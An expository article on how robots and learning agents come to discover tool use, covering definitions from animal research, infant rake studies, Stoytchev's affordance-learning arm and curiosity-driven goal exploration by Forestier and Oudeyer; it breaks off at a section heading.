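# How learning agents discover tool use

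## What counts as discovering a tool, and why it is hard

Tool use, in its simplest sense, is moving or holding one object to change the state of another. People do it all day, and some apes, monkeys and birds do it regularly. For about twenty years, roboticists and AI researchers have studied whether a machine can discover it without being told what a tool is. In a typical test, a robot arm stands at a table with a stick within reach and a ball slightly out of reach.

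A person who looks at that table sees the answer at once. The agent (the field's word for whatever observes and acts, either a robot or a character in a simulation) has only numbers. Some of them change with the joints of the arm, some with the stick and some with the ball, and at the start the agent has no reason to treat any group of them as an object. Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, built a small version of the problem in a 12 by 12 grid containing a tool, a tube and a piece of food. The agent received three colour values per cell, or 432 numbers at every time step. To discover the tool, the agent has to find out that it can change a few of those numbers directly and, through them, a few others that it can't otherwise change.

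### Which cases the word covers

Animal researchers have worked on defining tool use for much longer than roboticists have, and many start from Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition. Beck defined tool use as using a loose object from the surroundings to change more efficiently the shape, position or condition of another object, another animal, or the user's own body. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and must itself be responsible for orienting it well. A rat that presses a lever for food is not using a tool by this definition, because the lever is attached to the box. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use*, a brain-imaging study, quotes Beck's later remark that after 15 years of trying to define tool use he had "not been totally successful".

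In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, the computer scientists St. Amant and Horton (2007) found Beck's definition too narrow in some places and too broad in others. It excludes a bird that swings a hook on a string hanging from the rim of a tube to fish up a bucket of food, because the string is attached. Yet it might include a chimpanzee that puts a researcher's lost hat on its head, because the chimpanzee has changed its own "condition". St. Amant and Horton proposed that tool use is control over a freely manipulable external object, with the goal of either altering a target through "a dynamic mechanical interaction" or managing the flow of information between the user and its surroundings or other animals. The second goal covers a wild gorilla that tested the depth of a pool with a stick and altered nothing. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck accepted part of the criticism in 2011.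 *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023) reports that their revision of Beck's definition includes objects that are attached but still manipulable.

Definitions of tool use disagree about a chimpanzee that stacks two boxes and climbs up to reach fruit. Beck counts this as tool use. He argued that a chimpanzee that carried a single box and climbed on it would qualify, so it would be odd to exclude the cleverer animal. St. Amant and Horton reject the case because nothing in the stack moves once it is up, so there is no dynamic interaction. The target is also hard to identify. The boxes never touch the fruit, and if the chimpanzee itself is the target, then an animal that builds a mound to stand on would be a tool user too. They also imagine a long delay between the stacking and the climbing. Beck's "just prior to use" condition would then exclude the case, although nothing of interest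 has changed. The 2011 revision requires only that the user handled the tool at some point before, so it would seem to count the boxes as a tool with or without the delay.

In *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, Dani and Ramsey (2025) compared the leading definitions and found no criterion common to all of them. They did find that the older definitions and the 2011 revision involve a user, a tool and a target, with the user acting on the target by means of the tool. A climber who grips a rock supplies only two of the three. The definition "moving or holding one object so that it changes the state of another" keeps all three but drops most of the other criteria. It excludes the gorilla's stick, and a ramp that an agent drags to a wall and climbs is as arguable under it as the chimpanzee's boxes. Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Impacted Bones* that conclusions about a primate's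 mental and manual abilities may vary with the definition used. This problem is less serious for machines, as long as one describes exactly what the agent did.

Qin and colleagues want a robot's tool use to come from "purposeful manipulations", and they don't count an agent that reaches its goal through random exploration as using a tool. But if an agent begins by moving at random, its first successes are bound to be accidents. Discovery must therefore be the change from accidental to deliberate use, and it is hard to say when that change has happened. Stoytchev (2007), in *Robot Tool Behavior*, borrows a helpful distinction from psychology between exploring an object (finding out what it does), playing with it (finding out what one can do with it) and using it as a means to a definite end.

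Animal researchers test part of this with the trap-tube task, in which food lies in a transparent tube next to a trap and the animal must push it out with a stick from the correct side. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) reports that the few capuchin monkeys that solved the task needed long trial and error and kept making the same kinds of mistake. The experimenters interpreted this as success without an understanding of the cause. Some chimpanzees chose the correct side almost immediately after the experimenters rearranged the tube, although other researchers dispute that this shows understanding. Either way, the same method can be used on machines. A single success is weak evidence, repeated success shows that the agent has learned something, and success after a rearrangement begins to show what it has learned.

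### From hand to stick to ball

A coupling is a physical link through which moving one thing moves another. The arm needs two couplings to get the ball. The first, between hand and stick, forms when the gripper closes, and the stick then follows the hand in every direction. Some animal behaviour researchers, whose narrower notion of "tooling" Dani and Ramsey discuss, treat the body and the grasped object from then on as a single system with at least one new way to move. The second coupling, between stick and ball, is much more limited. It exists only during contact, and the stick can push a loose ball but cannot pull it. To bring the ball closer, the arm must first move the stick past the ball to its far side without knocking the ball further away.

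Stoytchev showed a simple way for a robot to notice the coupling between hand and stick. A camera tracked coloured markers on the arm and on a stick, and the program counted how often two markers started to move within a short interval of each other. The robot waved the stick for less than two minutes, and in that time the stick's two markers started to move at the same time as the two on the wrist, so in the data the stick behaved like part of the hand. At the beginning, however, the ball's coordinates stay constant through almost everything the arm does, so a learner that looks for patterns in them finds nothing to learn from.

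A few terms help explain how an agent might get past this. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to its actions, such as moving left when the stick and gripper are in certain positions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error using a numerical reward, for instance 1 when the ball arrives at the near edge of the table. If the agent gets 0 for everything else, even when the stick misses the ball by only a centimetre, the reward is sparse and the agent learns nothing from most attempts. Intrinsic motivation is a reward that the agent computes for itself, such as a bonus when the stick moves in a way the agent did not predict, or when the agent is getting better at something. A goal space is the set of outcomes the agent can aim for with one object. The ball's possible positions form one goal space and those of the stick's tip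 form another, so an agent can practise putting the tip in chosen places before it has any use for the skill. A world model is a learned predictor of what will follow an action. With a good one, the agent can compare the predicted results of several sweeps of the stick and carry out only the most promising.

### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities in this example are invented for the sake of round numbers. Suppose an attempt lasts ten seconds. An arm that moves at random touches the stick with probability 0.1. Having touched it, the arm grips it with probability 0.05, and having gripped it, brings it against the ball with probability 0.02. The chance that all of this happens in one attempt is

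0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

or one success in 10,000 attempts on average, about 28 hours of flailing. Luck varies around that average, and after 10,000 attempts there is still a 37% chance of no success at all. Nor does one success teach much. If the policy needs a hundred of them before it changes reliably, the bill is a million attempts, or 116 days.

Suppose the agent instead gets a signal for each link and practises the links in order, and that a link works every time once the agent has learned it. It then needs on average 10 attempts for a touch, 20 more for a grip and 50 more for a contact with the ball. The total is 80 attempts, 125 times fewer than the 10,000 that random movement needed. A hundred successes at every link take 8,000 attempts, or less than a day. The difference arises because the waiting times add up when the agent learns link by link, whereas they multiply when it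 waits for the whole chain to happen by chance. If a learned link works only 80% of the time, the 80 attempts rise to about 113. Another link with probability 0.1 would multiply the 10,000 attempts by ten but add only about ten to the 80.

The weak point is the reward signal. If the designers reward the agent for touching the stick, they reveal which object matters, which is a good part of what the agent was meant to discover. If the agent generates its own signal, it doesn't know which object matters and will spend effort on everything in view. The total effort is still manageable. If the table holds the stick and nine useless objects, each as slow to master as the stick, the agent needs 800 attempts instead of 80.

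The gridworld experiment of Wenke and colleagues is a small but real example of tool discovery. Their agent had 50 steps per attempt and received a reward only when it reached the food, which required using the tool first. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm alone, none of five training runs solved the task in up to 256,000 attempts each. With an added curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for events that its own predictor gets wrong, all five runs solved it, after an average of 102,000 attempts (standard deviation 60,000). At ten seconds per attempt, a real robot arm would need about twelve days to make 102,000 attempts. The learned behavior was also narrow, and the agents failed every altered version of the task except those that happened to come out identical to the original. The grid removed the hardest mechanical part of the task, since an agent next to the tool took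 hold of it by choosing the right one of four grasp actions.

### Infants and the rake

Human infants face the same chain when they learn to use a rake. In *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan (2014) tested five infants about once a month from the age of 12 months until each could fetch a toy with a T-shaped cardboard rake. The toy was always just out of reach, but they varied how it was connected to the rake. When the toy was fixed to the rake, every infant pulled it in from the first trial. So at 12 months they already acted on the fact that moving one part of a rigid object moves the rest.

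When a loose toy lay inside the head of the rake, the infants' success fell before it rose. They got the toy in half of the trials in the first session, in 33 to 39% over the next three, and in 90% or more after that. The researchers concluded that the early successes were by-products of tugging, because almost any tug on the rake dragged the toy along. When a tug fell short, the infants dropped the rake and reached with an empty hand instead of tugging again.

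When the toy was off to the side, or the rake was placed directly in the infant's hand, the success rate was 0% in the first two sessions, 13% in the fifth and 75% in the sixth. The infants were 16 to 20 months old when they succeeded, with a mean age of 17.8 months, and had needed 23 to 35 trials of this kind. Fagard and colleagues had expected infants to knock the rake against the toy increasingly often before succeeding. Instead, the infants alternated between wanting the toy, playing with the rake and bumping the two together, and none of these behaviours reliably increased before success. In every session, an adult demonstrated the solution after an infant's first failure, but the demonstration made a measurable difference only in the last session.

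This does not fit well with a simple picture in which each step improves in turn until the whole sequence works. The infants could hold the rake well, and contact between rake and toy was common long before they used the rake to get the toy. The researchers suspect that several abilities, including attention and the planning of movements, come together at around 18 months. But five children seen once a month are weak evidence that the change was sudden, since a gradual change over two weeks could have fallen between sessions. Practice may also have had some effect while the scores were flat. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use...* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues, 2016) compares the five with 60 infants who each had a single session. None of the 60 succeeded unaided at 14 or 16 months, while 10% did at 18 months and about 30% at 22.

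### What "emergent" leaves out, and what designers put in

Researchers who see a machine pick up a tool often call the behaviour emergent. They may mean that the training did not reward using the tool, that the agent never saw anyone use it, or that nobody wrote a routine for it. Any of these can be true without the others. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* includes an example from the chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. Four and a half months after banana boxes with steel lids appeared there, three adolescents independently began to lever at the lids with sticks. They had no one to copy, but the levering sometimes opened a box, so it was rewarded with bananas. Over the next year the habit spread to almost the whole community. One female levered at a box on her first visit to the camp, but she had had ample opportunity to watch the others from the vegetation, so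 her behaviour very probably had a different origin from the adolescents', even though it looked the same.

Reward needs particular care with machines. An agent that earns a point when the ball arrives gets no direct reward for using the stick, but if the designers have put the ball where only the stick can reach it, the agent can earn the point only by using the stick. Demonstrations also vary in how much they help. In one experiment that the 2016 review describes, 16-month-olds got little from watching an adult rake in a toy car. They connected the rake and the toy significantly more often if the adult had first tried and failed to reach the car and said "I can't get it".

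Supplied knowledge, the opposite of emergence, is everything the designers gave the agent before it started to learn. It comes in several kinds, and the stick scene has an example of each.

| Kind of supplied knowledge | Little of it | A lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent senses | Camera pixels | A list of objects that gives the position of the stick and of the ball |
| What the agent can do | Commands to single joints | A finished routine for picking up the stick |
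| Goals and rewards | None, or a point when the ball arrives | A bonus for touching the stick |
| The scene | Many objects, most of them useless | One stick within reach, one ball beyond it, a reset after every attempt |
| Design of the learner | A general-purpose network | A network that already treats the world as separate objects which act on one another |
| Earlier experience | None | Demonstrations, or training on video and text about how people handle things |

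The invented probabilities give a rough idea of how much such help matters. A grasp routine that never fails cuts the random arm's attempts per success from 10,000 to 500, and having the experimenter put the stick in the gripper beforehand cuts them to 50. Two robots may therefore sweep a stick behind a ball in exactly the same way, even though one needed 200 times as many attempts to succeed. An infant's 28 trials with a rake need the same correction, because the infant has already spent more than a year grabbing, dropping and banging things, and living with people who use spoons.

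## A robot arm that learns what each stick does by trying it

Stoytchev's robot could learn by waving a stick that the stick moves with its wrist, but not what the far end does to other objects. Stoytchev took up that question in 2005 in *Behavior-Grounded Representation of Tool Affordances*. A robot arm tried out five sticks on a hockey puck, recorded what happened, and used the record to move the puck to chosen targets. As far as he knew, it was one of the first studies of its kind. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an object lets a particular agent do. A hooked stick affords pulling a puck closer, but only to an agent that can hold the stick.

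### An hour with each stick

The arm had five joints, a gripper and a mobile base that let it shift sideways. A camera above the table tracked the wrist, the tool and the puck by their colours. Stoytchev made the tools from painted pine: a plain stick, an L, a T, and hooked versions of the L and the T. He modelled them on the tools that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler gave to chimpanzees between 1913 and 1917.

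Stoytchev programmed the robot's movements in advance. It could extend the arm, contract it, slide it left or slide it right, by either 2 or 5 inches (about 5 or 13 cm), which made eight choices. The wrist stayed perpendicular to the table while the tool slid over the surface. Another routine placed the wrist at a given offset from the puck. He called these movements exploratory behaviours. A separate routine grasped the tool at a fixed point low on its handle.

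For practice, the puck and the tool started in random positions. The robot grasped the tool, chose movements at random and checked after each one whether the puck had moved more than half an inch. If the puck ended up out of reach, a person moved it to another place on the table. Stoytchev stopped the practice after one hour per tool and doesn't report how many movements the robot made. If each took ten seconds, it could have made at most 360 in an hour.

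### The affordance table

Whenever the puck moved, the robot added a row to what Stoytchev calls an affordance table. Each row contains the grasp, the movement and its length, and observations from before and after the movement. An observation is a list of twelve numbers, three each for the puck's position on the table, its position relative to the wrist, its colour and the colour of the tool. The robot tells tools apart only by colour. Each row also has two counters, one for how often the robot has used the row and one for how often the puck then moved as it had before.

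*Learning the Affordances of Tools Using a Behavior-Grounded Approach*, Stoytchev's later account of the same experiment, illustrates a row of the table with the hooked T. The robot contracts its arm by 5 inches, the tool catches the puck, and the robot stores the movement together with where the puck was and where it went. If the puck had stayed still, the robot would have stored nothing, so the table lists only actions that worked at least once.

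Each row's "used" and "successful" counters start at 1. Whenever the robot uses a row to solve a task, it adds 1 to "used", and it also adds 1 to "successful" if the puck moved within 40 degrees of the recorded direction. A row with a "used" count of 4 and a "successful" count of 3 has an estimated 75% chance of working again.

### Choosing a movement

Given a target, the robot first finds the table rows that match the colours of the current tool and puck. It drops those with a success rate of 50% or less, then ranks the rest by how close each movement should bring the puck to the target. From the best 20%, it picks the row that requires the least repositioning of the tool.

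An example with invented numbers shows the steps at work. The robot holds the hooked T, the puck is 12 inches ahead of the wrist and 3 inches to its left, and the target is 10 inches closer to the robot than the puck is. Ten rows have survived the checks on colour and success rate. The best five are these:

| Row | Movement | Puck's recorded start, seen from the wrist | Puck's recorded movement | Expected distance to target |
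|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Contract 5 in | 12 in ahead, 4 in right | 5 in towards the robot | 5 in |
| B | Contract 5 in | 11 in ahead, 3 in left | 4 in towards the robot | 6 in |
| C | Contract 2 in | 12 in ahead, 3 in left | 2 in towards the robot | 8 in |
| D | Slide left 5 in | 10 in ahead, 2 in left | 4 in left | 10.8 in |
| E | Extend 5 in | 14 in ahead | 3 in away from the robot | 13 in |

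The best 20% of the ten rows are A and B. To use A, the robot would have to shift the tool 7 inches sideways. B's starting position is only an inch from the current one, so the robot picks B. It repositions the tool only if the mismatch is more than 4 inches, so it just contracts its arm. If the puck comes towards the robot as expected, B's counters go to 2 out of 2. The puck is now about 6 inches from the target, and the robot searches the table again.

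The 50% threshold makes the robot quick to give up on a row. A row it has never used in a task starts at 1 success out of 1, so a single failure lowers it to 1 out of 2, which is not above 50%. A row that has already worked once in a task stays usable after one failure, at 2 out of 3, but not after a second. Stoytchev chose the threshold so that the robot would soon stop relying on a damaged part of a tool. But one unlucky slip can also permanently rule out a good row, because the counters change only when the robot uses the row.

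### How well it worked

Stoytchev tested every tool with four targets and four starting positions of the puck, for 80 trials in all. One target was near the robot, one was far from it, and the other two were to the left and right along the middle of the table. The robot succeeded in 69 trials (86%). Each number below is out of 4, except the totals, which are out of 16.

| Tool | Near | Far | Left | Right | Total |
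|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| L-stick | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| L-hook | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| T-stick | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| T-hook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The perfect scores for left and right are less impressive than they look, because the puck always started on the same middle line as those two targets and a sideways push was enough. The robot scored 29 out of 40 on the near and far targets, where it had to get behind the puck or push it straight ahead without losing it. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a robot that picked its movements at random or with a conventional program for planning pushes, so it is hard to say how much of the 86% came from the hour of practice.

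Most failures happened because the robot pushed the puck out of the tool's reach. It looked only one movement ahead, and Stoytchev expected that looking two or three ahead would fix this. The plain stick, however, scored zero on the near target because none of the robot's movements turned the wrist, so it couldn't angle the stick behind the puck and draw it in as a person would. More practice with the same eight movements would not have uncovered this use of the stick.

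In a second experiment, Stoytchev simulated a broken tool. After the robot had practised with the T-hook, he replaced it with an L-hook of the same colour, the shape left when a T-hook loses its right hook. The robot kept using the T-hook's table. In the sequence he describes, it first tried to move the puck with the missing hook, and the puck did not move as recorded in the table. After several attempts, the rows for that side had dropped out of the table, and the robot finished the task with the left hook. It succeeded in all 16 trials, starting each one with the original T-hook table.

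However, a broken tool is easier to adapt to than one that gains a new part, because the robot only has to stop using some of its rows, and the remaining rows are still correct. During a task the robot updates counters but adds no rows, so a tool that gained a hook would be no more useful to it until another practice session.

### What Stoytchev supplied

The robot started learning with most of the steps connecting hand, stick and puck already built in. Colour tracking gave it the separate positions of its wrist, the tool and the puck. A grasp routine picked up the correct object by the correct end, so the robot was already holding the tool in every movement that counted. Another routine brought the tool to the puck. The program recorded only the puck's motion, so the robot never had to work out which object mattered.

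Nobody demonstrated anything to the robot, and it received no reward for using the tools. For each ready-made movement, it discovered which part of a tool moves the puck and in which direction. It did not learn that the object was a tool, because its program could treat it only as one.

Stoytchev deliberately left out grasping. He distinguishes the ways a robot can attach a tool to its body, which he calls binding affordances, from the ways the tool can then act on other objects. *Toward Learning the Binding Affordances of Objects* describes his study of the former, in which a simulated robot applied random sequences of behaviours to objects and looked for regularities in how the objects were placed relative to its body.

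### Why movements instead of shapes

Stoytchev argues that whether an object is a tool depends on the robot as well as on the object. A rake that is too heavy for an arm is not a tool for that arm. If a person gave the robot the outline of each tool and let it work out what a hook is for, the outline would leave this out. A robot that instead stores each tool as the outcomes of its own movements records only things it can do.

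Stoytchev also argues that a robot should learn only what it can verify for itself, an idea with roots in an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. By contracting its arm, a robot can test whether that movement still brings the puck closer, but it can't easily test whether a description such as "this is a T-shaped object with two hooks" is still true. The robot passed such a test with the broken hook, without needing a concept of breakage.

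He also built two tools to show that the robot does not need to perceive a tool's shape. One ended in a V and the other in a Y, but the ends were made of metal too thin for the colour tracker to detect, so the tools looked the same to the robot's camera. After an hour with each, the robot had recorded different puck movements for the two. It then used the V to push the puck to the far target. The puck zigzagged as the left and right sides of the metal struck it in turn.

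The robot can discover only those uses that its movements happen to produce, as the plain stick already showed. Stoytchev points out that macaques similarly struggle to learn to push things away with a tool, a movement they don't use in their daily routines. He proposes letting the robot learn new movements, preferably from people experienced with tools, but its discoveries would then depend even more on what someone else supplies.

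### Carrying knowledge over to a new stick

The table cannot generalise, so the robot starts from nothing with every new tool, even one that differs from a familiar tool by an inch. Sinapov and Stoytchev (2007), in *Learning and Generalization of Behavior-Grounded Tool Affordances*, replaced the table with a learned predictor. A simulated arm made 600 random movements with each of six tools, the five shapes from before and a round paddle. For each movement, the program had to predict which direction the puck would go, and a prediction counted as good if it was within 20 degrees of the actual direction. A random guess would be good about 11% of the time.

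The quality of the predictions depended most on which part of the camera image the predictor received. Each input was a small square cut from the image, with every pixel labelled as tool, puck, gripper, arm or background. Sinapov and Stoytchev compared squares centred on different things. With a decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of simple tests to the input, squares from the middle of the image gave between 41 and 72% good predictions, depending on the tool. Squares centred on the puck gave between 85 and 94%.

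The same choice made the predictor useful for tools it had not been trained on. After training on the plain T, it made good predictions for the hooked T 87% of the time. After training on the L-hook, it made good predictions for an L-hook a third larger 84% of the time. From the plain T to the paddle, the rate was 77%, still far above chance. The predictor probably worked on new tools because the puck reacts only to the part of the tool that touches it, and a straight edge next to a puck looks much the same on a T as on an L. The errors were concentrated around the tools' corners, where a small difference in position changes which way the puck goes. A method that, like the old table, stored every case and looked up the most similar ones made good predictions for the enlarged hook at most 56% of the time.

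These results only test prediction, since the simulated robot did not use its predictor to bring a puck to a target. Sinapov and Stoytchev left that for later work. Their follow-up, *Detecting the Functional Similarities Between Tools Using a Hierarchical Representation of Outcomes* (2008), added two rotating movements and had the program sort the puck's paths into groups after 1,200 trials per tool. Based on these groups, the program rated the L-stick and L-hook as the most alike and the plain stick and a Y-shaped stick as the least alike. With the L-stick, rotating to the right brought the puck closer, an effect the robot could not have found using only the original four directions of movement.

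### Learning from one demonstration or from recordings

Stoytchev's robot spent its hour on random movements, many of which presumably missed the puck. Brown and Sammut (2011), in *Tool Use Learning in Robots*, reduced these wasted movements by letting a robot first watch someone do the task. Their simulated robot, a small wheeled machine with a gripper, had to get a box out of a narrow tube that was closed at one end. It could drive to things, pick them up and put them down, but it had no movement for pulling with a tool.

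A teacher in the simulator pulled the box out of the tube once with a hooked stick. The robot divided the demonstration into pieces at the moments when objects started or stopped moving, and matched the pieces to actions it already had. It could not match the piece in which the stick and the box moved together, so it treated this as a new action. The action left the box outside the tube, which was the condition for picking it up, so the robot took this result as the action's purpose.

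This left open what sort of stick would do and where to put it, so the robot designed its own experiments to find out. It kept two descriptions of a good tool and its position, a very specific one based on the successes so far and a general one that excluded the failures. It then tried whichever available tool and position best fitted the specific description. A success on a slightly different case loosened the specific description, and a failure tightened the general one. After twelve experiments the robot had learned that the tool needs a hook at a right angle, on the same side as the box, touching the back of the box. It took 10 to 15 experiments to learn to push an object through an open tube, and 9 to 13 to learn to push a ramp up to a platform.

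The robot that learned from twelve experiments had much more to start with than the one that moved at random for an hour. The simulator gave it the position and orientation of every object, and Brown and Sammut gave it ready-made concepts such as "touching" and "attached at a right angle", a planner, and the assumption that a tool action consists of positioning followed by use. They also left out errors in sensing and movement. Above all, the teacher had already shown that a stick could solve the problem. Brown and Sammut's earlier *An Architecture for Tool Use and Learning in Robots* describes a design in which the robot would also find out how a stick moves an object, by placing the stick against each side of the object and trying its basic motions one by one. This is close to what Stoytchev's robot did.

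In *Detecting Features of Tools, Objects, and Actions from Effects in a Robot*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2018) also had people choose the movements, guiding a humanoid robot through 36 short tasks with a rake or a stick already in its hand. The robot pushed or pulled a ball, boxes and cylinders, with the tool held high or low, while the system recorded camera images and the angles of the arm's six joints ten times a second. One neural network compressed each image to 20 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next moment's numbers and joint angles from the current ones. The second network's internal values for the pulling tasks fell into separate clusters for rake and stick and for high and low, although nobody had labelled the tools or the actions.

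To test the system, Saito and colleagues gave it an unfamiliar rake, one of two unfamiliar boxes, and a picture of the desired result. The program searched for the internal values that would lead from the starting picture to the desired one, and the network then generated the joint movements. When the picture showed the box pulled in, the robot pulled with the rake held low and the box slid towards it. When the picture showed the arm in the same final position but the box unmoved, the result differed between the boxes. With one box, the robot held the rake high and passed it over the top. With the other, the network generated images in which the rake had turned into a stick. Saito and colleagues count this as correct, since a stick would have left the box in place, but the robot was still holding a rake and they could not carry out the movement. A test with one new rake and two new boxes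 is too small to show how far what the network learned about tools extends beyond the 36 recordings.

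## Curious robots that set their own goals

Stoytchev's program had one slot for a tool and another for a puck, so the robot never had to find out which object was which. *Modular Active Curiosity-Driven Discovery of Tool Use* (Forestier and Oudeyer, 2016) dropped this distinction. Its simulated arm received the positions of 15 things, two of which were useful sticks, and got no outside task or reward. The program set its own goals, such as bringing the end of a stick to a certain spot, and practised them. A year later Forestier and Oudeyer, who worked at the French computer science institute Inria, tried a similar program on a real robot.

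### Fifteen things, two of them sticks

The simulated arm is 1 unit long, has three joints and a gripper, and moves in a flat plane. Two sticks, each half a unit long, lie within its reach. One ends in a magnet and the other in Velcro. Three magnetic toys and three Velcro toys lie beyond the hand's reach, and the arm can reach only one of each kind with the matching stick. The scene also contains four black squares that never move, and a "cat" and a "dog" that wander at random. Counting the hand, there are 15 objects, and the arm can affect only five of them: the hand, the two sticks and two of the toys.

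An attempt lasts 50 time steps. Twelve numbers determine the whole movement, three for each joint and three for the gripper. Afterwards the agent receives the positions of all 15 things and the state of the gripper at three moments during the attempt, 93 numbers in total. The simulator then puts everything back in its place.

Grabbing a stick or a toy takes little precision. The gripper holds a stick if it closes within a quarter of a unit of the handle, and a matching toy follows the stick's other end once that end comes within a quarter of a unit of the toy. The arm therefore never has to get behind a loose ball without knocking it away.

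### Choosing a goal and reusing an old movement

The simplest way to explore is to try random movements, which the researchers call motor babbling. Most random movements touch nothing of interest. In goal babbling, the agent instead picks an outcome at random and looks for a movement that would produce it. Forestier and Oudeyer added a choice of object before the choice of outcome. They called the result model babbling, because the agent keeps a separate model of how its movements affect each object. One attempt goes like this:

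1. The agent chooses an object, for instance the magnetic stick.
2. It chooses a random goal for that object. For the stick, the goal is six numbers that say where its end should be at the three moments.
3. It searches its memory for the past attempt in which the stick came closest to this goal, takes the twelve numbers of that movement, changes them slightly at random and carries out the result.
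4. It stores the new movement together with what happened to every one of the 15 things.

The last step leads to tool use. Suppose the agent is trying to swing the magnetic stick to the left and happens to catch the magnetic toy. Even if it missed its goal for the stick, its memory now holds a movement that moves the toy. The next time it chooses a goal for the toy, it can start from that movement.

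Forestier and Oudeyer also tried a more elaborate version of the third step. It fits a linear predictor to the ten most similar past attempts, then searches for the movement that should come closest to the goal. This version can find a movement that lies between several old ones, while the lookup can only repeat an old movement with small changes.

### Learning progress

An agent that chooses objects with equal probability spends two thirds of its goals on things it cannot affect. Forestier and Oudeyer therefore tested a version that prefers objects with which it is getting better. After each attempt it computes

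progress = | D(g, s′) − D(g, s) |

Here g is the current goal and s is what the object did. The agent also looks up the most similar goal it has set for this object before, and s′ is what the object did then. D is the distance between two outcomes, divided by the largest distance possible for that object, so that distances for a hand and a toy are comparable. If the earlier result was 0.30 away from the current goal and the new one is 0.10 away, the progress is 0.20.

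One lucky attempt says little, so the agent keeps a running average for each object, which the researchers call its interest:

new interest = 0.999 × old interest + 0.001 × progress

The interest starts at 0, and the attempt above would raise it to only 0.0002. In 90% of attempts, the agent chooses an object with a probability proportional to its interest. In the other 10%, it chooses any of the 15 at random, so that it keeps checking objects that have been useless so far. Computer scientists call such a rule a bandit algorithm, after the problem of a gambler trying to find which of several slot machines pays best. If the hand had an interest of 0.06, a stick 0.03, the cat 0.01 and everything else 0, the agent would choose the hand about 55% of the time, the stick 28%, the cat 10% and each of the other twelve objects 0.7%.

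In a run that Forestier and Oudeyer describe, the agent's interest in its hand rose first. While practising with the hand, the agent came across the magnetic stick, and its interest in the stick rose after about 10,000 attempts. Practising with the stick then led it to the toy, which became interesting after about 20,000 attempts. Its interest in the black squares and the unreachable toys stayed at exactly zero.

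The idea of seeking out learning progress was about ten years old by then. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a four-legged robot lay on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. The robot preferred actions whose consequences it was learning to predict fastest. In the tool experiments, learning progress instead means improvement in the agent's control over an object. Oudeyer also proposes learning progress as an explanation of human curiosity, and points out that 17-month-olds attend longer to learnable patterns in an artificial language than to unlearnable ones. This is consistent with his proposal, but infants might prefer learnable patterns for other reasons.

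### What the simulated arm explored

Each agent made 100,000 attempts, and Forestier and Oudeyer ran every version 100 times. They described a toy's path by its position at the three moments, divided the space of possible paths into a million cells and counted how many cells each agent reached. Agents that moved at random reached a median of 73 cells. The table gives the medians for the agents that set goals, first with sticks that followed the hand exactly and then with sticks that jittered in the gripper.

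| How the agent set its goals | Lookup, exact sticks | Lookup, jittering sticks | Predictor, exact sticks | Predictor, jittering sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal for all 15 things at once | 14 | 16 | 245 | 387 |
| Random choice of object | 415 | 508 | 555 | 623 |
| Choice by learning progress | 536 | 517 | 870 | 987 |

The largest gain came from treating the objects separately. With the lookup, which finds the past attempt closest to a goal, an agent that set a single goal covering everything did worse than random movement, and in at least a quarter of cases the toy never left its starting cell. Such a goal might be to have the magnetic toy on the left, the cat on the right and a black square in the corner. The closest past attempt is usually one in which the things the arm can't affect happened to be in the right places.

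Choosing objects by learning progress instead of at random raised the median number of cells by 29% with the lookup and exact sticks, and by 57% with the predictor. With the lookup and jittering sticks, it made almost no difference (517 cells against 508). Forestier and Oudeyer also tested how accurately the agents could put each of the two toys in 1,000 chosen places. With the lookup and exact sticks, the median miss was 0.035 units after choice by learning progress and 0.046 after random choice. After training with jittering sticks, random choice gave the smaller miss, 0.248 against 0.285. Learning progress helped less than the separation into objects did, and not under all conditions.

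### A joystick, a second robot and a ball

The real-robot experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) used a small 3D-printed humanoid torso called Poppy. Two joysticks stood in front of its left arm. The left one did nothing, while the right one controlled a second robot, a kind of toy crane, which could swing round and hit a tennis ball in a slightly sloping arena. A ring of lights grew brighter as the ball rolled faster, and if the ball touched the edge, a sound played whose pitch depended on where it hit. To make a sound, Poppy had to push the right-hand joystick so that the crane hit the ball hard enough to reach the edge.

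The program again had a list of 15 things. Poppy could affect seven of them, six never moved, including its own disabled right arm, and two moved at random. Each attempt was a five-second arm movement determined by 32 numbers, and another 310 numbers described the outcome. Two Raspberry Pi computers handled both the learning and the control of the robots, and a run of 5,000 attempts took about ten hours.

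Agents that chose objects at random sometimes moved one object while pursuing goals for another. When they moved randomly or pursued goals for the hand, they moved the left joystick in about 10% of attempts, but almost never the right one. They moved the right joystick in about 5% of attempts when pursuing goals for the left one, presumably because an arm busy with one joystick sometimes bumps into its neighbour. They moved the crane in about 15% of attempts when pursuing goals for the right joystick, compared with less than 5% when the goals were for the hand or the left joystick.

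These shares explain why ten hours were enough. An agent that picks one of 15 objects at random, and makes a purely random movement every tenth time, aims at the left joystick in about 300 of its 5,000 attempts. In about 15 of those, it accidentally touches the right joystick. It stores these movements and can build on them in its roughly 300 attempts at the right joystick, about 45 of which move the crane. As in the invented example of the chain of probabilities, the waiting times add up instead of multiplying. Reaching for the left joystick helped the robot learn to use the right one, although the left joystick was useless in itself and a designer would be unlikely to reward the robot for touching it.

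### Why aiming only at the ball failed

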